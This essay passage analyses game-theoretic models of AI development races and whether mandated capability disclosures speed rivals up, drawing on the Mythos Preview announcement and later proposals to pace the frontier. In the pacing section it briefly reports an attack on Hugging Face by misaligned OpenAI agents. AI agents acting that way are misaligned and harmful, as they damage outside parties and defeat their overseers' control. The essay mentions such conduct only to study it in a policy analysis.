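Suppose two equally careful rivals each have a 50% chance of winning, and an 80% chance that their AI will be safe if they do. Enmity is 0.9, so the loss on the right-hand side is 0.9. One rival considers a shortcut that would lower its chance of safe AI to 76%, a relative fall of 5%. If the shortcut raises its chance of winning to 52%, a relative rise of 4%, the ratio of the fall to the rise is 1.25. That is more than 0.9, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. If its chance of winning rises to 60% instead, the ratio is 0.25 and the shortcut is worth taking. On the cliff, the ratio is practically zero.

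A reader replied to the post that real races mostly have no cliff, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot. On that view, teams probably do little harm by learning somewhat more about one another. Another reader suggested treating AI development as a game with hundreds of rounds, in which investing in capability in one round brings more money and power for the next. That would change the problem more fundamentally than adding luck does.

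### How much luck there is in the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the slope into a full model. It keeps x, μ, s and η but has two states competing over a dangerous military technology. Each has a performance level k, equal to x − s, and the chance that state i beats state j is:

**exp(m × kᵢ) ÷ [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]**

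Here exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

The next table shows the effect of different values of m. The last column is calculated from the model's payoffs for two states with an enmity of 0.9 that know they are exactly level. Each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη) or 1, whichever is smaller.

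| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 | Safety when level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | Nearly 100% | 11% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of catching up and the stronger one doesn't need to take risks. But if they learn they are close, they cut corners drastically. The overall effect depends on which case is more common and how strongly states react in each case.

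Decisiveness mostly affects how close rivals behave. As the last column shows, they go from no precautions to complete safety as decisiveness falls and luck matters more. States with private information adjust more slowly. A weak state never learns that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks, hoping its rival is weak too, and it wins more often when luck matters more. Public information can therefore be safer when decisiveness is low. At very low decisiveness, both sides choose complete safety whether information is public or private, because cutting corners barely helps.

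Emery-Xu and colleagues solved the public case numerically. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information made the race safer when m was below 6 and riskier when it was above 6. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. But at m = 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, so a race can be decisive in this sense even if the leader often loses.

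Nobody has measured m for AI. The 2023 article suggests judging it by how certain competitors are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and an extra year's effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well, so decisiveness had risen. Beliefs matter as much as facts, because a state that wrongly thinks a technology is imminent will cut corners as if it were.

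Emery, Park and Trager (2022) applied the model to AI developers in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the race would be more decisive if progress came from running known methods on more computers, since everyone can see what a lead in computing power is worth, and less decisive if success required an algorithm that nobody has found.

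The 2023 article also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness and chooses less safety. When nobody knows any capabilities, weighting the winner's and loser's safety equally lowers the chosen safety level by 45% at η = 0.9, unless the cap of 1 applies. This version probably fits AI better, because a developer in second place can also lose control of a model.

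### The limiting case in numbers

When m has no limit, the model's strategies are simple enough to work out by hand. They are the ones in the first table, and for two competitors they give these risks of disaster:

- public information: η/μ − η²/3μ², if μ is at least η;
- private information: (1 + η)²/3μ², if μ is at least 1 + η;
- private information: 1 − 2μ/3(1 + η), if μ is smaller than that.

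The following figures for η = 0.9 are a calculation from those strategies and do not appear in the article.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Public information | Private information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 65% | 44% |
| 1.44 | 49% | 49% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% | 0% |

At μ = 3, a competitor with private information cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.9. The winner's capability is that low only when both competitors' are, which happens in 40% of races, and the average risk in those races is 33%. With public information, the leader cuts corners whenever the capability gap is below 0.9. This is both more frequent and riskier, happening in 51% of races with an average risk of 53%.

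At μ = 1, nobody can reach 1.9, so with private information every winner cuts corners. With public information nearly every winner does too, but a leader that can see it is well ahead takes fewer risks, so public information is slightly safer even though the race is perfectly decisive. Publication is therefore harmful in a highly decisive race only if differences in capability are large compared with what a competitor gains by cutting corners.

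The published example with m = 6 needs a similar qualification. It sets μ to 1.44, which is almost exactly the value at which the two risks become equal in the limit. Public information is riskier at first above m = 6, but the difference must shrink to almost nothing as decisiveness keeps rising.

The article's condition for this limit, labelled (2), appears to contain an error. It makes public information riskier if μ > ((1 + η)³ + η²)/3η. Both the 2022 draft and the journal version have the cube, but the strategies give a square, and the squared condition applies only when μ is at least 1 + η. With η = 0.9, the printed condition puts the turning point at 2.84 instead of 1.44. At μ = 2, it implies that private information is riskier, but the risk is 38% with public information and 30% with private. The error makes publication look safer than it is for some values of μ, but it doesn't affect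 the explanation of why decisiveness matters.

### When rivals can respond

In the models so far, competitors choose once and never react to one another. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace the frontier, meaning to let capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. Whether profit-seeking firms could do this without a government forcing them depends on how each would respond if another cheated.

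Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built a model to answer that question. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The model uses these quantities:

- A is a firm's capability, which grows at whatever speed the firm chooses.
- g is the speed at which a safety threshold rises. It lies between 0 and 1, and the firms can't change it.
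- λ is the hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives while the more capable firm is above the threshold. At or below the threshold there is no risk.
- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β, which is smaller, is the rate at which profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profit.

A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pacing means both firms develop at speed g, exactly along the threshold. If they race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. When λ is smaller than this extra growth, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, so no agreement to pace can last.

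Fudenberg and Koh then added a lag, L, between a firm's internal progress and the moment its rival can see it. Their Proposition 4 describes when pacing can survive the lag. For a constant hazard, it comes to this:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing at any lag.
- If λ is at least that large but below (1 − g)α, they can sustain it only if L is no longer than a certain limit, L*.
- If λ ≥ (1 − g)α, they can sustain it at any lag.

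When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the proposition replaces λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The middle case then also requires that the hazard never reach (1 − g)α, so the proposition does not cover every situation. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so although visibility makes pacing possible, the firms still have to settle on it.

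In the middle case, each firm paces as long as everything it can see is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever once it isn't. A cheat therefore gets L units of time in which to race unnoticed, and builds up a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival then starts racing, but never catches up. The value of cheating, written B(L), adds the profits before detection to those afterwards:

**B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg)t − Λ(t)) dt + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ from L to ∞ of exp(−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)) dt**

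Λ(t) is the hazard that the cheat has accumulated by time t. The value of pacing is 1/(r − g(α − β)), and L* is the lag at which the two values are equal.

This example uses invented numbers, with g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.5, r = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4. The two boundaries are 0.25 and 0.5, so this is the middle case. Pacing is worth 1/0.75, or 1.33. Since Λ(t) is 0.4t, the value of cheating simplifies to 1.538 − 0.427 × exp(−0.65L).

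| Lag (L) | Value of cheating | Value of pacing | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.33 | Yes, barely |
| 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.33 | This is the limit |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.33 | No |

The longest tolerable lag is about 1.13 time units, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to raise its capability by one point. The example does not convert this unit to months. The limit is very sensitive to the hazard, falling to 0.29 when λ = 0.3 and rising to 1.96 when λ = 0.45. Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats is then more likely to destroy its own profits.

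In the model, the lag ends when a firm deploys its technology, which is also when the technology starts to earn money and create risk. If the rival could see internal progress earlier, the same formula would apply with the shorter delay in place of L. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that assessors embedded in a company could shorten the delay this way.

### When news of a pause travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model by the same two economists, in which a firm that wants to stop needs its rival to notice. Two firms advance until each decides to stop, and a stop is permanent. Disaster is possible only while at least one firm keeps advancing. The rival learns of a stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω, so ω measures the speed of monitoring.

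If each firm learns instantly when its rival stops, both stop by the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from going further, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will want to stop too. A delay weakens this reasoning, because the first firm to stop loses ground and still faces the danger until its rival finds out.

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Measured in units of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 1.2. The critical monitoring speed is rα/(λ − α + β), or 1/15. If news takes longer than 15 time units on average, the firms may stop, but they may also race until disaster strikes, even though each would be better off if both stopped. With faster news, they always stop eventually.

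Faster monitoring doesn't always help, however, if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. A firm may then prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. It loses less by waiting when news arrives quickly, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. In the same example, both can agree to stop immediately if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 time units. That agreement no longer holds when the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, but stopping becomes attractive again below 0.56. According to a calculation from the published formulas, this reversal occurs only when each firm puts the chance between about 7% and 12%. This range is narrow, but it describes competitors who deeply distrust each other, as rival states might.

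### Why the models disagree

| | What competitors choose | What rivals learn | Effect of greater visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety, once | How capable each team is | Usually more danger |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety, once | How capable each state is | Less danger in uncertain races, often more in decisive ones |
| Fudenberg and Koh (September) | Speed, continually | How fast the other has been going | Pacing becomes easier |
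| Fudenberg and Koh (July) | When to stop, for good | Whether the other has stopped | Usually less danger, except at some low levels of trust |

The models of 2013 and 2023 treat capability as fixed before the race begins. A competitor that learns a rival's capability learns where it stands, but can respond only by taking more or less care. The models have no later round in which a rival could punish recklessness, so no competitor holds back for fear of retaliation.

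In the two 2026 models, firms choose how capable to become. Each firm sees evidence of its rival's conduct and can respond by racing or stopping, and the prospect of that response makes restraint worthwhile. The same information, such as a rival's level of capability, may therefore provoke recklessness in a single contest but support cooperation in a continuing one. Armstrong and colleagues partly recognised this in a footnote, warning that secrecy could interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

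The models also differ in what a competitor can win. The older ones have a single prize, which gives a close rival a strong reason to gamble. In the newer ones, both firms earn profits for as long as no disaster occurs, so the firm that is behind also has something to lose.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

A continuing race is more realistic over several years, because frontier developers release one model after another, watch what their competitors release and change their plans. Their capabilities depend on how much they spend and what they choose to work on.

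But the single contest may fit the last few weeks before a release. By then, the developer has finished training the model and can't make it much more capable, though it can still shorten testing. If it learns that a competitor is about to release a similar model, it faces a choice close to the one in the 2013 race model. How much it gains by going first depends on decisiveness, which is probably moderate for an ordinary commercial release because customers can switch later. Decisiveness would be far higher if a small lead let a developer use its AI to build the next model faster and stay ahead for good.

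In the older models, developers' capabilities are also independent of each other, so large gaps are common. Real developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, and several may have similar capabilities. When capabilities are public, a gap of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.9 would give a safety level of only 11%. Secrecy might not help such developers much, because each could guess roughly where the others were. None of the private-information formulas covers the case where rivals can make such guesses.

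The pacing model optimistically assumes that a disaster would end both firms' profits, and this hazard discourages each firm from cheating. But an accident that killed 100 people could meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk and still leave the industry intact. For disasters of that kind, the hazard to the firms themselves could fall below the lower boundary, and then no amount of visibility would sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

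The pacing model also has only two firms, while the real race has several developers and at least two major powers. A developer that paces has to watch all of them, and a single one that refuses to take part could undo the arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own, and to test its assumptions against real races.

### What the disclosure laws would let rivals see

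The models assume that rivals see exact and truthful information about overall capability. The laws require much less precise disclosures. A summary of dangerous-capability tests gives a rival only a partial picture of how good a model is, and the rival may already have a better one from public benchmarks or from using the model. Much of the other required information describes how careful a developer is, which corresponds to s, but the older models examine only what happens when capability, x, becomes public. Neither model predicts whether a developer that saw its competitor taking fewer precautions than expected would take fewer itself or use the information to complain to customers and officials.

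Timing matters most in the pacing model, and the public documents do little to shorten the lag. Developers must publish California's transparency report by the time they release an AI model, but in the pacing model the lag ends at release anyway. The documents that could shorten it are the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and, in the EU, the forecasts of when a company will reach its next risk tier. Developers send both to officials in confidence.

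All these models concern what rivals see, and a confidential filing doesn't change that unless it leaks. It avoids the reckless racing between close competitors that Armstrong and his co-authors feared, but it also doesn't reassure a developer that its competitors are holding back. A regulator could still affect the race by acting on what it reads. For example, it could announce that a developer had exceeded an agreed pace, without giving technical details. The lag would be the time from the developer's first departure from the agreement to that announcement. With quarterly filings, a developer could race for almost three months before it had to send the summary.

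## How rivals respond to disclosed capabilities in practice

Race models show when rivals might react badly to learning about one another's capabilities. To conclude that a real disclosure law makes AI more dangerous in this way, one has to accept four premises:

- rivals did not already know what the disclosure contained;
- they learned it from the mandated disclosure, and not from a product launch or a leak;
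- they responded by speeding up rather than by taking more care;
- the extra speed did more harm than the disclosure did good.

The first of the state laws took effect only in January 2026, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer speeding up because of a filing made under these laws. The available evidence comes from older arguments about openness, Cold War history and voluntary announcements by AI companies.

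### Christiano's estimate of the costs and benefits

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, argued that sharing information about what AI models can and cannot do significantly lowers the risk from powerful AI. He accepted that it would also attract investment and speed up AI progress, which he thought was somewhat harmful. He put the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harm, which he called a wild guess.

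In his view, most of the benefit comes from people not being taken by surprise. A company bases its security spending on what a thief could do with its model, so if it underestimates the model, it will guard it too weakly. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities when they can see them. Clear evidence also makes reckless positions harder to defend.

He expected the harm to be smaller because the people advancing AI fastest already worked with the models and knew their abilities well. A published evaluation mostly informs everyone else. The people advancing AI fastest were also running into shortages of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would speed them up relatively little.

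Christiano also thought that speeding up AI progress now would partly slow it later, because earlier investment leaves fewer easy gains. He suggested that a day of acceleration might lead to half a day of delay later. A day when AI is very powerful might be worth twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers would have real dangers to study and politicians would be paying attention. On those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost earlier.

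This part of his case is weaker in late 2026 because the period he wanted to save time for has largely arrived. If a day now is worth as much as a day next year, the same acceleration means a net loss of half a day. His other points don't depend on the date.

One reader who commented on his argument worried that developers would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous capabilities to show that they had the most capable model. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluation team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many AI agents completed each task. Policymakers could learn what AI can do from such a table without rivals learning much about who was ahead. The state laws rule this out for their public reports because they require each developer to publish its own.

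Another commenter thought the answer depended on what people would have tried anyway, and pointed out that large companies might each build something risky only because they expected the others to. Christiano also claimed that better agents built from language models would be comparatively safe because people could follow their reasoning step by step. A third commenter rejected this claim, expecting developers to train models by trial and error on whole tasks, which would make them harder to check. This commenter still thought sharing capability information was good overall.

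### Developing the most capable AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

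Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear both competitors and being stopped by the public or the government. A few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe while using it to build even stronger systems. Openness would bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to study the models and criticise the company's safety arguments.

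He now rejects the third premise, because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also rejects the first premise for China, because he expects its government to find out by spying. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since it hid the atomic bomb from overseers in Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo's proposals go much further than the state laws. A company whose models reached an agreed score would publish its best internal results on every capability measure it considers important. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, while keeping the weights secret. Kokotajlo concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate this drawback.

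One reader objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so published internal results could point rivals towards the right research and help them persuade investors to pay for it, and access to the models could let rivals copy their abilities. Another reader replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already, but that the wider public does not and, without a credible source, can dismiss warnings as hype.

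The first reader added that companies that spend more on secrecy may also spend more on safety, in which case transparency would help reckless companies at the expense of careful ones. A law that binds every large developer reduces this problem within its jurisdiction, but not with foreign competitors it doesn't cover. Neither reader offered a measurement, but the first suspected that the disagreement came down to how large the speed-up would be, while the other thought the main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind.

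### Cold War precedents

The best-known example of publicity setting off a race is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year, the United States created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and passed a law to fund science education.

American officials already knew before Sputnik, however, that a satellite launch was possible. Both countries had announced satellite plans in 1955, and US intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might be ready in 1957. The launch changed what voters and Congress would pay for. An AI disclosure could likewise move politicians even if every expert in the field already knew what it contained. This is the most serious difficulty for Kokotajlo's claim that rivals will race anyway. But Sputnik was a spectacular demonstration that people could hear on the radio, and few safety reports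 will have a similar effect.

The "missile gap" shows that a country can speed up its weapons programmes because it knows too little about a rival's. In the late 1950s, some American estimates projected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States had already accelerated its own missile programmes. Accurate Soviet disclosures would have removed much of the reason for doing so.

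In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, corrected the error by publicly setting out how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States was. The speech reassured Americans but alarmed and humiliated the Soviet leadership. Some historians think the humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. No neighbouring country had started a nuclear programme in reply, but this is weak evidence that secrecy avoids provoking rivals, because those neighbours had little ability to build a bomb and probably could not have raced even if they had known. The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa called off its test under pressure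 from several governments. Exposure led to some restraint in this case because stronger states could apply pressure.

These cases show that each response is possible, but not how often it happens. All three also concern governments and weapons. A company that falls behind loses customers, which is usually a milder threat than falling behind a military rival.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

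The fullest recent test of how AI rivals respond to disclosed capabilities began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

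The company described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unpatched flaws, it published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that hide the details but would let it prove later that it had known them. It also published benchmark comparisons with its next-best model and the price partners would eventually pay. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that a 244-page system card and briefings for the American and British governments accompanied the announcement.

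Rivals learned from the disclosure that the model's skill at hacking came from general ability in coding and reasoning, so they could expect their own models to acquire the same skill as those models improved. This is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, because the disclosure conveyed a general idea but not how to train such a model.

Anthropic chose to publish much of this material. California law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a transparency report, but it does not require prices, comparisons with older models or examples of flaws. Some information also reached rivals through a leak. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, quotes a technology commentator who used documents leaked via *Fortune* to work out that Anthropic regarded the model as a new tier, larger than its Opus models. The case is therefore much better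 evidence of how rivals respond to news of a capability than of the effect of a mandate.

### What competitors and governments did next

OpenAI made the first prominent move about a week after Anthropic's announcement. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security-related requests, and extended its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* treated this as effectively a direct response to Anthropic. But OpenAI had already launched the access programme in February, according to heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos*, so Anthropic's news can't explain why the programme exists, though it may have affected the timing or scale of the expansion.

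On 7 May, 30 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Recent tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The first stage of training a large model typically takes three to six months, so OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had almost certainly begun GPT-5.5 before that announcement and was already on course to match the capability.

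Chinese developers had more to learn from the disclosure, because Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China. Several of the reactions that ChinaTalk translated were about being excluded from access. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned that Chinese security companies could not use Mythos or the flaws it had found, and would have to develop the technology themselves. The analysts were giving a reason to speed up, but they were responding to Anthropic's decision to share the model with American companies. Chinese companies would have faced the same disadvantage if Anthropic had shared the model in the same way and published nothing, though fewer people would have known about it.

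Over the summer, the Chinese security company 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws that the company said could compete with Mythos, according to AInauten's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic’s export ban drags on*. By mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot had released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

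In August 2026, Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* mentioned reports that ByteDance was developing a rival to Anthropic's Mythos. OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos* says the company was at an early stage of training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, three times the size of the largest Chinese model then released.

ByteDance's timing fits a response best, because a training run at an early stage in August probably started after April. The reports compare the model with Mythos but don't say that Mythos prompted it. Developers have been building larger models for years, and ByteDance also faced competition from Moonshot. 360's comparison with Mythos shows at least that the announcement had set a standard the company wanted to meet in its marketing.

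The US government gave foreign developers another reason to build substitutes. In June 2026 it issued an order that kept Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, from non-American users. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that companies and governments would now explore models from elsewhere, and another source expected the order to "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Customers who cannot buy an American model have a reason to want an alternative, even if nobody has published the American model's scores. If the announcement helped cause the order, it indirectly added to this demand.

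Governments mostly worried about attacks. Within days, the US Treasury had discussed the risk to banks with Wall Street leaders. By May, Axios reported that the White House and Silicon Valley were urgently debating how to keep such models away from malicious users. Without the disclosure, officials might not have known so soon about the capability they were trying to control, which counts against the third premise. The June order also partly reflects the race, because it denied the models to both allies and rivals.

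### Other ways of catching up

Even if a disclosure makes rivals try harder, they still need a way to improve their models. One way is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DW reports that AI developers commonly do this to some extent, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of sending their models huge numbers of questions to extract advanced reasoning. The White House called the practice "industrial scale" in April 2026, and Beijing rejected the accusations as baseless.

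Competitors need access to a model to distil it. One Chinese commentator quoted by ChinaTalk feared that when companies stop selling their best models, laboratories that are behind will be unable to distil them and will find it harder even to learn how the models solve problems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale, so it may have helped competitors less than if it had released the model without a safety report.

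People also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which released its first open-weight model in July 2026. The same month, SpaceXAI published the software behind its coding agent, and Nvidia was expanding its family of open models. Accidents can reveal even more. In late March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly released more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, and a security researcher quoted in the Chinese press thought the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to catch up.

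Theft is hard to observe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, run between 2020 and 2024, in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Stealing model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in all of them. Players risk nothing by stealing in a game, so this shows only that people who imagine themselves in a race readily think of theft.

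These channels have kept the followers close. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a safety report saved the followers a week, it would close about 8% of a three-month gap. Nobody has measured how much time a report actually saves them.

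Both estimates compare models that the public can use. A disclosure about an unreleased model, which outsiders can't distil or test, could save rivals considerably more time.

Anthropic's decisions about what to redact suggest which details a developer thinks would help its competitors. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

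Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The summaries that state laws require are more like the conclusions than the removed evidence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling information dangerous to share, so its redactions do not establish that publishing the material would have made the race less safe.

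### Disclosure as an aid to restraint

Rivals may also use what they learn to slow down together, as the pacing model described earlier allows. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI had begun to advance drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

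Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could verify its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help remove legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

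Companies that want to pace one another need to measure how fast each is going. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure and published OpenAI's own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern.

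His measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text the model has not seen, and a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss. For example, a loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, the same as if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half.

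Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a series of limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that he was "responding in kind". This is the clearest documented case of a frontier developer reacting to a competitor's disclosure of internal capability data.

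The circumstances were favourable because Anthropic had already called for pacing. Outsiders had also pressed it to follow OpenAI's example, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that opposed pacing might have read the figures and published nothing.

The same figures could also encourage a race. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2 and further still in an unreleased model. A competitor could conclude that pretraining is worth more investment again. Two weeks is too short to tell whether any competitor has drawn that conclusion.

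Mowshowitz thought it would be fine at first if outsiders could not compare the numbers between companies, because the change in each company's own figure over time matters most. That would suit pacing rather well, since rivals could see whether a company was speeding up without seeing exactly who was ahead. In the older race models, knowing who is ahead leads to recklessness.

A common limit requires comparable numbers. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400. If one divides the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.7 and 1.0. The first appears much closer to the limit, although neither is better. Dividing the total loss by the number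 of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies would also have to use the same test text.

More seriously, the measure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

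Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on pre-training perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that the limit would be good but not as good as other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game it.

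Anthropic has suggested monitoring the development process as well as the models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A rival could learn from the research figure that a competitor was accelerating, and from the oversight figure whether it was doing so carefully. Evidence of care might make a safety-minded rival less afraid of slowing down.

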